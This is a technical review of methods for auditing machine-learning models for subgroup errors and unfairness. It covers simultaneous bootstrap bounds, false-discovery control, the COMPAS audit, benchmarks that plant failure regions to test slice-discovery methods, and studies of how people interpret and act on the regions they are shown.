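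Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose a region of 100 applicants has a true error rate of 16%, twice the usual. A test at the 5% level would detect this about 75% of the time with all 100 applicants and 56% of the time with 50. The search also has only half the data, so it may not find the region at all. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes the same trade-off in research on treatments, where splitting requires no assumptions but can lead to fewer discoveries. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) compared using the same data twice, known as "double dipping", with estimating effects on a separate sample of 500 people. The separate sample gave much wider intervals.

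Some recent methods correct the estimate for how the subgroup was selected, without splitting the data. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) corrects the estimate for the subgroup of patients with the largest observed benefit by working out which results are typical of a subgroup selected this way. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) repeatedly adds random noise to the estimates for all candidate subgroups at once to see how selection affects the estimate for the chosen subgroup. It then gives a corrected estimate and an interval that accounts for the selection.

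Both papers deal with treatment effects, but a region's error rate is also an average over cases, so the same approach should work. However, if the candidates came from a search of the same data, the noise method's guarantee treats the list as fixed and doesn't account for the chance that new data would have produced a different one.

### Certifying a group and flagging a group

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed an audit for many groups at once. It needs only held-out cases and the model's predictions for them. They define the disparity of a group G as

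ε(G) = E[ L | G ] − θ

where L is any score for a prediction and θ is a target. If L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and θ is the overall error rate, this is the same as DivExplorer's divergence. Other choices of L and θ give nearly every measure of group fairness.

An auditor can use this definition to certify groups the model serves acceptably or to flag groups it harms. To certify a group, the auditor assumes that its disparity is too large until the data rule this out. To flag one, the auditor starts from the opposite assumption, that the disparity is tolerable. Many groups will be neither certified nor flagged. For example, if the tolerance is 5 points and a group's error rate is 4 points above average, give or take 6, the true gap could be anywhere from −2 to 10 points, so the data rule out neither assumption.

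An audit can easily lose this middle category. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever a test fails to find a significant disparity. Suppose the target approval rate is 50% and a model approves 6 of the 20 people in a group. The paper's test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so at the 5% level the group passes as fair despite a gap of 20 percentage points. A company could obtain such certificates by testing very few people.

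### Why flags can have a weaker guarantee

For certification, Cherian and Candès calculate *simultaneous* bounds, meaning that in large samples there is a 95% chance that every bound in the audit is correct. An auditor can therefore look through all the groups, pick the worst and still trust its bound.

For flags, Cherian and Candès limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. At a limit of 10%, an audit that raises 20 flags might include two false ones, and nobody can tell which. They accept this because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. A false flag leads someone to investigate and find nothing, while a false certificate may end an investigation that would have found real harm. This argument is weaker when flags go straight to loan officers, who may learn to ignore them. A lender might want a stricter limit for regions it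 includes in training materials.

To control the rate, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts with a p-value for each group, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were exactly at the tolerance. The procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 1/m of the limit, where m is the number of groups, the next with 2/m, and so on. It flags every group up to the last one that passes. The older Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false flag, compares them all with 1/m of the limit. With ten groups and a limit of 10%, the comparison might look like this:

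| Group | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If the other six p-values are all above 0.10, Bonferroni flags two groups and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

Both corrections are common in medical audits. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup, whether chosen in advance or discovered by software, with all other patients and applies Bonferroni. *KAISEN* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg. To get its p-values, it randomly reassigns the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and counts how often the gap in error rates is at least as large as the real one.

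### The bootstrap, step by step

To find out how far chance could move the disparities, Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap, which treats the held-out data as a stand-in for the population. For the lender's 10,000 applications, the simultaneous bounds take four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 applications at random from the held-out data, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
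2. Recalculate every group's disparity and subtract the original value.
3. Multiply each change by the group's share of the original data and by its share of the new sample. Record the largest result across all groups.
4. Repeat this 500 times and find the value t that 95% of the recorded results don't exceed.

If P(G) is the group's share of the data, the lower bound on its disparity is

(observed disparity) − t / P(G)²

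and upper bounds work the same way in the other direction.

The multiplication in step 3 keeps small groups from inflating the margin for every group. In a group of four people, one changed case moves the error rate by 25 percentage points. Without the multiplication, the largest change would nearly always come from such a group, and the auditor would have to apply the same wide margin to a group of 5,000. Bootstrap estimates of that margin would also be unreliable.

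Multiplying by the shares makes the bounds valid, but dividing by P(G)² at the end makes them useless for all but the biggest groups. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale. They divide each result in step 3 by

s(G) = max( P(G), 0.01 )^1.5 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of L over all cases, and they multiply t by s(G) in the bound. For any group with at least 1% of the data, the margin then grows with 1/√P(G), as it does in an ordinary confidence interval. The table shows each margin relative to the margin for a group with half the data:

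| Group's share of the data | Without rescaling | With rescaling | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 25 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 707 | 22 |

Groups far below 1% still get hopelessly wide bounds, and the largest groups get slightly wider ones than before, because t itself changes.

In tests on artificial data, Cherian and Candès looked for intervals where the model's error was acceptably low. With 1,600 cases, the rescaled bounds confirmed 74% of these intervals and the original bounds confirmed 38%. The guarantee that all the bounds will be correct in 90% of trials holds only approximately in small samples. They were all correct in 81% of trials with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600.

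To test flags, the auditor runs the bootstrap separately for each group. The typical size of the changes across resamples gives a standard error, which the auditor converts to a p-value. Suppose a group's false positive rate is 12 percentage points above average, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 3 points. The gap then exceeds the tolerance by 2.33 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.01.

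### Auditing COMPAS

Cherian and Candès used this method to audit the COMPAS reoffending scores. They had records of 6,781 people and formed 58 subgroups by race, sex and age, although the section on flagging gives the number as 48. They flagged subgroups where the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk was more than 5 points above average, holding the false discovery rate at 10%.

Earlier work had found a high false positive rate among African-American defendants. The audit traced that rate to the younger defendants in this group, and it also flagged nearly every other subgroup of people under 25. A judge who had heard only about race would not know to doubt a high-risk label for a young white defendant.

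Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, argued that a fairer measure is how often a high-risk label is right. The audit certified with 90% confidence that the label is right more often for African-American defendants than for white defendants, by at least 1.87 percentage points. A label can be right more often for one group and still be given to a larger share of that group's members who would not have reoffended, if the group reoffends at a higher rate overall.

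The audit also flagged three subgroups for whom the label's accuracy was more than 5 points below average: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each subgroup contains the next, so a single problem among young white women may explain all three flags.

The procedure seems to be cautious about raising false flags in practice. On census data with 89 subgroups, where the researchers could check each flag against a much larger dataset, at most 4.5% of flags were false on average. This is well below the 10% limit, so the procedure probably misses some real disparities. It is also fast, taking less than a second per COMPAS audit on a laptop, according to the journal version of the paper (Cherian and Candès, 2024).

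### Bounding 1,275 intervals at once

Simultaneous bounds are also useful for conformal prediction, which returns a range of plausible answers instead of one. A typical guarantee is that the range contains the true answer 90% of the time. But this is an average over all cases, and the range could contain the answer 98% of the time for most applicants and 60% for newcomers. (This rate is also known as coverage, which has nothing to do with how often a model abstains.)

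Cherian and Candès tested a conformal method on artificial data in which each case had a single attribute between 0 and 5. They considered every interval with endpoints at multiples of 0.1, giving 1,275 overlapping groups. With 95% confidence, the method's predicted range contained the true answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

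These are worst-case figures, and the true rates may be much better. In a smaller example with 400 cases, the bounds for two intervals were 81.1% and 80.1%, while the true rates were 92.4% and 89.5%. The lender could use such bounds to rule out very poor performance in any age band, but not to identify the worst band.

### Groups too small to judge

No correction can make up for a lack of cases. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, a group of four can never show a significant disadvantage at the 5% level, because even four refusals would have a one in 16 chance, or about 6%, of happening by chance alone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) works out the refusal rate at which the disadvantage becomes significant for a group of any size.

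*KAISEN* marks groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that the mark is not evidence of equal treatment. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups unresolved and publishing their sizes, their raw gaps, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. An auditor can then collect more data or merge similar groups. If there is already reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which facts the model uses and how the protected attribute could influence them. For a group of four refused applicants, an auditor could start by reading their files.

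### Newer tests, and how much they add

Tang and colleagues' test replaces the bootstrap with *empirical likelihood*, which adjusts the weights on the held-out cases as little as possible until the disparity equals some proposed value. The more the weights have to change, the less plausible that value is. In their simulations with ten groups and 8,000 cases, confidence regions meant to contain the true disparities 95% of the time did so 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the unscaled bootstrap.

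A simplified version was over 1,000 times faster, but with 2,000 cases it reached only 91.3%, worse than the bootstrap's 93.3%. The bootstrap needed only about 1.5 seconds per audit, so the faster version saves little time per audit.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) report that a high-risk COMPAS label is right at least 2.51 points more often for African-American defendants than for white defendants, a stronger result than the earlier 1.87. However, they give the number of defendants as 2,174, while Cherian and Candès used 2,525. Their calculation also treats the rate for white defendants as exact, although it is estimated from the same data, and allowing for that uncertainty would lower the bound. A difference of 2.51 points counts as a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3.

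The same paper proposes a more sensitive *screening* test for early warnings, where missing a problem may cost more than a false alarm. The researchers simulated 1,000 people in 26 groups, half of them clearly over the tolerance:

| | Formal test | Most sensitive screen |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 19% | 58% |
| Average share of flags that were false | 4% | 16% |
| Audits with a false flag when every group is exactly at the tolerance | 5% | 90% |

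Separating the two purposes makes sense, but the screen is hard to recommend. Part of its evidence comes from comparing two random halves of the same group, which provides no information about how the model treats that group. In large samples, this comparison flags 5% of harmless groups at random. The formal test could instead be loosened until it raised as many false flags at the tolerance as the screen does. By the paper's formulas, it would then catch 44% of violations one standard error above the tolerance, compared with 38% for the screen, and would rarely flag a group well within the tolerance.

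### When the population or the model changes

All these guarantees require held-out cases from the population the model will serve, with reliable outcomes. If the police miss some reoffenders, the audit will count correct high-risk labels for those people as false alarms. A lender has no repayment outcomes for the people it refused.

The auditor must also be able to state the family of groups. The family can be infinite, such as all age ranges, but not so flexible that it can single out any set of cases, including the model's own errors. For more flexible families of groups, the calculation may be impossible in practice, because finding the worst group can be as hard as the problems Hsu and colleagues studied. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data then.

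A result for a group can become outdated even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, a fifth of the applicants under 25 were credit newcomers, and the model was wrong about 13% of the under-25s. If newcomers grow to half of that group, the error rate rises to 23%.

Cherian and Candès extend their audit to this kind of change by replacing membership of a group with a weight, w(x), that can be any number from zero up:

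ε(w) = E[ (L − θ) × w(X) ] / E[ w(X) ]

A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives the ordinary disparity. To see what would happen if newcomers became four times as common relative to everyone else, the lender gives them a weight of 4 and everyone else a weight of 1. The 200 errors on newcomers then count as 800, and the overall error rate rises from 8% to 12.2% (1,400 in 11,500).

The bounds can hold simultaneously for an infinite family of smoothly varying weights, so the lender doesn't have to predict which change will occur. For such a family, the bootstrap's search for the worst case reduces to a standard matrix calculation that takes about 1.5 seconds. With 1,000 cases from the conformal example, the researchers chose a weighting concentrated on three separate intervals and showed that the range still contained the true answer at least 84.0% of the time. They suggest that developers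 of self-driving cars could use the method to check each new environment as the cars encounter it.

Reweighting the held-out data by recorded facts can account for a change in who applies, but not for a change in how similar applicants behave. In a recession, more applicants with the same recorded facts will default, and only new outcomes can reveal this. Reweighting also can't help with people missing from the held-out data, such as farmers if no farmer has ever applied.

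A new model needs a new audit, because the old model's predictions are no longer relevant. If a lender repeats an ordinary test every month, each test adds another chance of a false flag. Sequential tests remain valid however often the lender checks the results, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use.

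## Scoring methods on data with known failure regions

A statistical test can confirm that a model performs poorly in a region, but it can't reveal the regions a search missed. To count those, the lender would need a complete list of its model's failures, which would make the search unnecessary. Plumb and colleagues point out that the error rate of the slices a method returns can't show how well the method works either, because any random set of the model's mistakes would have an error rate of 100%.

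Researchers test methods on planted regions. They train models to fail in regions they have chosen, run a method without giving it the regions' definitions, and count how many it finds.

### How to plant a failure

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one planted region. Most used everyday photographs, and the rest used chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. The researchers started with data that already had detailed labels and altered the training set in one of three ways:

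- **Rare subgroup:** they removed cases until a subgroup made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- **Misleading correlation:** they selected cases so that an irrelevant attribute often accompanied the right answer.
- **Noisy labels:** they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subgroup.

In one example of a misleading correlation, the researchers trained a model to spot neckties in photographs of celebrities. They selected 30,000 photographs in which neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8. If half the people wore each item, that would mean 45% wore both, 45% wore neither, 5% wore only a necktie, and 5% wore only eyeglasses. The model correctly classified 99.1% of people without neckties, but only about half of the people without neckties who wore eyeglasses. Domino returned a slice whose ten most typical photographs all showed people with eyeglasses and no necktie.

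Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a setting only if the model's accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower in the planted region than elsewhere. Such a model may still have other weaknesses, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. The researchers therefore also ran tests with simulated models, which are random number generators that produce extra errors in the planted region and scatter the rest at random. In these tests, Domino did better with CLIP's embeddings than with those of BiT, a network trained only on images, but there was no difference in the tests with trained models.

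Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, SpotCheck, uses artificial images of simple shapes, and the model predicts whether an image contains a square. The images in each dataset vary in six to eight features, such as the colour of a circle or the texture of the background. Each dataset has one to three planted failure regions, each defined by five to seven features, where every training image has the wrong label. The models classified 99% of images outside these regions correctly and almost none inside, so they had few failures that weren't planted.

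Less drastic changes did not reliably produce the planted failures. When the researchers gave wrong labels to half the images in each region, 36 of 50 models learned all the planted failures. With 30% wrong labels, only five did. When they left the regions out of the training data, none did, although missing data is a common cause of failure in practice.

### Only the best match counts

The usual score is *Precision@10*. A slice discovery method ranks the cases in each slice by how well they fit it. For each planted region, the researcher looks at the top ten cases in every slice and finds the slice with the most cases from that region. If there are m planted regions, then

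Precision@10 = (1/m) × Σ ( highest number of cases from region i in any slice's top ten ) / 10

with the sum over the planted regions. Suppose a hospital's model has two, collapsed lungs without a chest drain and healthy lungs with one, and a method returns three slices:

| Planted region | Top ten of slice 1 | Top ten of slice 2 | Top ten of slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, no drain | 9 | 1 | 0 |
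| Healthy, with drain | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The best matches contain 9 and 4 correct cases, so the score is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. Slice 3 doesn't affect the score. If the method returned another 50 slices of unrelated X-rays, the score would still be at least 0.65, because only the best match for each planted region counts. But a doctor would be much worse off with 53 descriptions to read instead of 3.

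Extra slices can raise the score by luck. If a planted region contains 20% of the cases, a slice of randomly chosen cases will have about two cases from that region in its top ten. Among 100 such slices, the best will typically have five or six, for a score of about 0.55. A fair comparison should therefore give every method the same number of slices.

Precision@10 also ignores everything below the top ten. Konforti and colleagues add a second score, *matched ground-truth frequency*, which uses the same best matches but looks at the whole slice:

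MGF = (1/m) × Σ ( cases from region i in its best-matching slice ) / ( all cases in that slice )

If slice 1 has 40 X-rays, 30 of them from the first region, and slice 2 has 60, 15 of them from the second, the MGF is (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.50. The score for a slice's top ten images can differ widely from the score for the whole slice. On a dataset of birds, Domino's best-matching slices were 72% correct in the top ten but 17% correct overall. A person who saw the top ten images might understand the problem, but software that flagged the whole slice would mostly flag the wrong cases.

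### Why recall and false alarms are hard to define

Neither score measures how much of a planted region a method found. If the first region contained 300 X-rays, slice 1 would cover only a tenth of it. *Recall* would measure this share, and a false-alarm rate would measure how many slices match no region. Both require a rule for when a slice matches a region, and slices often split a region or merge several.

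In SpotCheck, a slice belongs to a planted region if at least 80% of the slice's images come from that region. The region counts as found if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the region's images. Suppose the region is 100 photographs of zebras, and a method returns one slice of 45 photographs that include people and another of 40 that don't. Together the slices cover 85% of the region, so the method gets credit for finding it. Plumb and colleagues reason that a person who saw both slices could combine them.

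A slice that merges two planted regions, such as one with 50 zebras from one region and 50 elephants from another, counts as a false alarm. Every image in it comes from a real failure, but the slice matches neither region because only half its images come from each. Merging accounted for much of what the methods missed in SpotCheck. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten cases where PlaneSpot had merged regions, and in eight of them the regions were easy to tell apart on a plot.

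Researchers also disagree about whether splitting a failure region into several slices is bad. Konforti and colleagues prefer small, uniform slices because a large one can hide different problems, such as separate failures on young blond men and on those with rosy cheeks. They therefore reject completeness, a measure that rewards keeping a region in one piece. Plumb and colleagues worry that narrow slices mislead people. In one of Domino's published examples, the planted region was people wearing glasses, but the slice showed men wearing glasses. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the model was biased by sex. This second concern seems more serious for warnings, because a description that is too narrow leaves people unwarned about the rest of the region.

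False alarms are even harder to count, because a slice that matches no planted region may be a real failure that nobody planted. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, ruled this out in their own benchmark, GESD. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on more than 12,000 photographs. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 42 failure groups, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these groups. Zhang and colleagues then replaced every error outside the groups with the correct answer.

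Recall was measured by asking a language model whether each group was related in meaning to any slice a method had returned. By this standard, GH-ESD found 90% of the groups and HiBug2, a method that searches combinations of descriptive tags, found 71%. However, the language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses.

### How the methods compare

Domino found 36% of the planted regions by Eyuboglu and colleagues' criterion, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They also checked its descriptions on everyday photographs. Domino ranked the region's correct name, or a synonym, first out of thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on how they had planted the region, and in the top ten in about half.

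The methods ranked in a different order on SpotCheck. Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on real photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and lowered both 80% thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. Barlow is an older method based on decision trees.

| Method | Regions found, artificial images | False alarms, artificial images | Regions found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
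| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, and the ranking of Spotlight and Domino reversed. Plumb and colleagues attribute part of the reversal to CLIP, which Domino uses and which was trained on photographs rather than drawings of squares. The false-alarm rates are probably too low, because they leave out each method's lower-ranked slices and the tests in which it found nothing. All the methods found a smaller share of the failure regions when a model had several, whereas many earlier tests had planted only one.

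Later researchers have reused these benchmarks. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes tests on a reproduction of SpotCheck and on dcbench, the public version of Domino's settings. The table below gives Precision@10 from three more recent comparisons. MCSD is Yu and colleagues' method based on manifold compactness. ViG-FACTS is a version of FACTS, which exaggerates a model's biases before looking for slices.

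| Data | New method | Domino | Best other rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CB-SLICE 0.78 | 0.72 | GEORGE 0.22 |
| CelebA, predicting sex | CB-SLICE 0.92 | 0.63 | HiBug2 0.55 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | CB-SLICE 0.82 | 0.70 | GEORGE 0.83 |
| MNIST-Sum, adding two digits | CB-SLICE 0.95 | 0.44 | HiBug2 0.50 |
| Waterbirds | GH-ESD 1.00 | 1.00 | ViG-FACTS 1.00 |
| CelebA, predicting blond hair | GH-ESD 1.00 | 0.90 | ViG-FACTS 1.00 |
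| NICO++, strongest correlation | GH-ESD 0.69 | 0.27 | ViG-FACTS 0.65 |
| GESD, object detection | GH-ESD 0.73 | not tested | HiBug2 0.63 |
| dcbench, misleading correlations | MCSD 0.47 | 0.36 | Spotlight 0.32 |
| dcbench, rare subgroups | MCSD 0.61 | 0.53 | Spotlight 0.29 |
| dcbench, noisy labels | MCSD 0.61 | 0.52 | Spotlight 0.43 |

Only the CB-SLICE rows in the table use concept bottleneck models trained in two stages. In each comparison, the researchers' method came first or about level with the best rival. CB-SLICE has an advantage here because it sorts only the model's errors, while Domino and GEORGE sort all the cases. If half of a model's errors come from one planted region, even picking errors at random would be right about half the time.

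Domino's scores vary widely between papers. On Waterbirds, where the planted regions are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, it scored 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues'. This may be partly because Konforti and colleagues took their held-out data from the training set, where these combinations are rare, instead of the official validation set, where they are not. The two CelebA rows aren't comparable because the models predict different things.

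PlaneSpot found the most regions in SpotCheck but came last on dcbench, with scores from 0.18 to 0.29. One likely reason is that PlaneSpot relies on the base model's embedding. SpotCheck trains a model to give the opposite answer throughout the planted region, so the embedding has to encode where the region is. But a model that has seen few examples of a subgroup may not represent it separately. A lender would therefore do better to choose a method by its results on the test most similar to the lender's own problem than by how often it has won.

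### DEIm tests methods on text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduces DEIm, a benchmark for text classifiers. It covers nine datasets, with tasks such as judging grammar, recognising sentiment and detecting toxic comments. The paper also proposes Edisa, a mixture model similar to Domino's.

The "Discover" part is similar to warning someone about a new case. A method learns its slices from labelled text, then picks new texts that it predicts the classifier will get wrong, without using their labels. The table shows how many of these texts the classifier got wrong, averaged over the nine datasets. The classifiers are three language models from before the chatbot era.

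| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Lowest confidence | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

Choosing the texts on which the classifier was least confident worked at least as well as Domino. Edisa's lead is sometimes based on very few cases. On the grammar data with BERT, 24 of the 38 texts it chose were misclassified, compared with 21 of the 38 least confident ones. Raising one of Edisa's settings from 0.15 to 0.2 reduced that share from 63% to 50%.

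In the "Explain" part, Hua and colleagues plant failure regions using linguistic features such as negation, sentence length or a mention of a religion. They collect the classifier's errors on texts with one feature, mix them with an equal number of randomly chosen texts, and check whether a method groups the errors together. On average, Edisa recovered 59% of the planted cases and Domino 54%. Average precision was 19% for both. This is hard to interpret because about half the texts in each test are planted cases, so a random selection should do better. Hua and colleagues write that Edisa had higher recall in every case, but in their results Domino had higher recall on comments about gender and race.

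In the "Improve" part, the classifier abstains on the texts a method picks out, reverses its answers on them, or trains on more texts of that kind. Edisa usually raised accuracy more than the confidence ranking did. But Edisa works only with classifiers like BERT, not directly with the GPT-type models that most people now use. The benchmark also assumes that a single feature can describe each slice.

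### A few famous biases

Waterbirds and CelebA appear in two of the three recent comparisons. Each has two planted regions, so a perfect Precision@10 means 20 correct images. Several methods already score 1.00 on Waterbirds in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so that test can no longer distinguish between them.

Researchers who know where a model fails can also tune a method until it finds those regions. In SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra models with known failures. Spotlight found 88% of the planted regions when its minimum slice size was 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half when it was 0.5% or 4%. A hospital looking for unknown failures can't choose settings this way, so it should expect worse results than the published ones.

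Methods that use a language model also have an advantage on famous datasets, because the model's training text probably covered their biases. GESD is newer, but its groups are ones that experts recognised as difficult, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. GH-ESD scored 0.62 on GESD using only hypotheses that a language model proposed from general knowledge, and 0.21 using only patterns from the data. Most of its success therefore came from difficulties that someone could have guessed beforehand.

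### Unknown failures and real decisions

Researchers also can only plant regions that they can define with existing labels. Yu and colleagues criticise benchmarks for this, since a model may fail in ways that no label captures. Their compactness measure doesn't need such labels. On dcbench, it ranked the methods in mostly the same order as Precision@10, though it reversed Domino and Spotlight on misleading correlations. MCSD also came first on compactness, but this is weak evidence in its favour because compactness is part of MCSD's objective.

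Some methods have found failures that nobody planted. On MNIST-Sum, CB-SLICE returned a slice in which the model misread a handwritten 3 as a 2 and so got the sum wrong. Konforti and colleagues could judge such slices only by looking at them, so their study doesn't report how often CB-SLICE finds unknown failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues stress how much Domino still misses and warn that tools like it could give people a false sense of security.

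A good match with a planted region also doesn't mean a warning about it will improve decisions. IntegrAI cut errors on driving scenes more than Domino did, although it matched planted regions there slightly less well. Plumb and colleagues propose showing people the slices and asking them to write down where they think the model fails. If someone writes "zebras outside", researchers can collect new photographs of zebras outside and measure the model's accuracy on them. This would test the conclusion a person draws from a slice without needing planted regions, but it wouldn't test whether they then make better decisions.

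## What people do with the regions they are shown

A warning about a region where the model's predictions really are unreliable or unfair can still fail, because the person may misread it, or may understand it and decide no better than before. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran the kind of test that Plumb and colleagues proposed.

### Half of the descriptions were wrong

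Johnson and colleagues trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and studied its naturally occurring mistakes on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, 60 in all. The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Every participant saw 12 slices, each shown as 20 photographs with the model's misses outlined in red, and described where the model seemed to fail. Three people saw each slice, which gave 180 descriptions.

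To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers used CLIP to find the photographs of broccoli that best fit the description, and kept up to 40 that actually matched. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for broccoli in general. They left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs.

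| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 descriptions were correct. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more planted regions than Domino on the same collection of photographs in Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, but its higher score there did not lead to more correct descriptions from people. Participants who saw a handful of random errors still named a real weakness about a third of the time, which is more often than one might expect.

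All three percentages may be too high. To estimate the model's general accuracy for an object, the researchers used the 100 images that CLIP rated closest to a phrase such as "a photo of a giraffe". These are probably clear, typical pictures that the model handles well, so almost any description of something less typical would look like a weakness. The comparison between the three sources is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

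### Why a tidy slice can mislead

An obvious theme in a slice's images does not seem to be a good reason to trust the slice more. Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between how many of a slice's 20 photographs fitted a description and whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

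Plumb and colleagues warn that a slice may contain only the failures from a larger group, which helps to explain this. For example, a slice can show 20 missed giraffes, all behind fences, even if the model detects giraffes behind fences as often as other giraffes.

One participant wanted to retrieve other images to see how good the description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that software look for images that contradict a description, since existing tools mostly retrieve ones that resemble the examples a user already has.

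### Three readers, three descriptions

People also interpret the same slice differently. Of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three readers gave equivalent descriptions of only 10. Two of the three agreed on another 18, and all three differed on the remaining 12.

Photographs that share one feature usually share several. Twenty pictures of distant skiers may also have bright snow, small figures and a slope running to the left, and people will notice different features depending on what they already know. Some slices have no single theme. About 30% of the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices fitted fewer than half of the photographs.

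Johnson and colleagues point out that disagreement over how to describe a slice can help a team of developers, who can discuss several candidate descriptions. A doctor looking through the images alone has only one interpretation and no way to test it. A description that someone has already checked would serve the doctor better than a gallery of images to interpret.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* also reports that people had trouble learning where an AI is reliable. Crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. In the main condition, 50 people studied nine worked examples and wrote a lesson after each one. Of these people, 25 named the topics correctly, 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good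 at people" when the topic was musicians, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. When the examples came from LIME, a tool that highlights the words that most influenced an answer, 14 of 50 people got the lessons right.

The researchers scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer. The people they taught scored 58.2 out of 100 and those they did not teach scored 57.6, although only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Among the people taught, those with accurate lessons scored 62.8 and the others scored 53.5.

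Most of the nine-point difference came from questions that people answered themselves, where those with accurate lessons scored 73.9 and the others scored 60.6. This may be because people who write careful lessons are also more careful readers, rather than because they understood the AI better. On questions they handed to the AI, people with accurate lessons scored 53.4, not far above the AI's 46.7 on the whole test. They often didn't follow their own correct notes, even though the notes were on the screen.

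### Training people on traffic lights

Mozannar and colleagues taught people IntegrAI's regions, so people didn't have to write the lessons themselves. In each lesson, the learner judges a blurred road photograph and can press a button to use the AI's answer. They then find out whether they and the AI were right, and which region the photograph belongs to. The lesson describes the region, recommends using or ignoring the AI there, gives the accuracy of people and the AI in that region, and shows a gallery of examples. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

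The experiment had four groups of 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs per condition. One group worked both with and without the AI, and another, after being trained, worked both with and without recommendations on the screen. A recommendation appeared whenever a photograph fell in one of the regions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI" | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
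| No AI | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| AI, no training | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| AI with recommendations, no training | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |
| AI after training on Domino's regions | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| AI after IntegrAI training | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| AI with recommendations after IntegrAI training | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |

The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time. Untrained people did no better with the AI than without it. IntegrAI training raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer per 20 photographs, a significant difference after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). This was a demanding comparison because even the untrained people had read a card giving the AI's accuracy overall and in several categories, such as 62% for scenes with one to four traffic lights.

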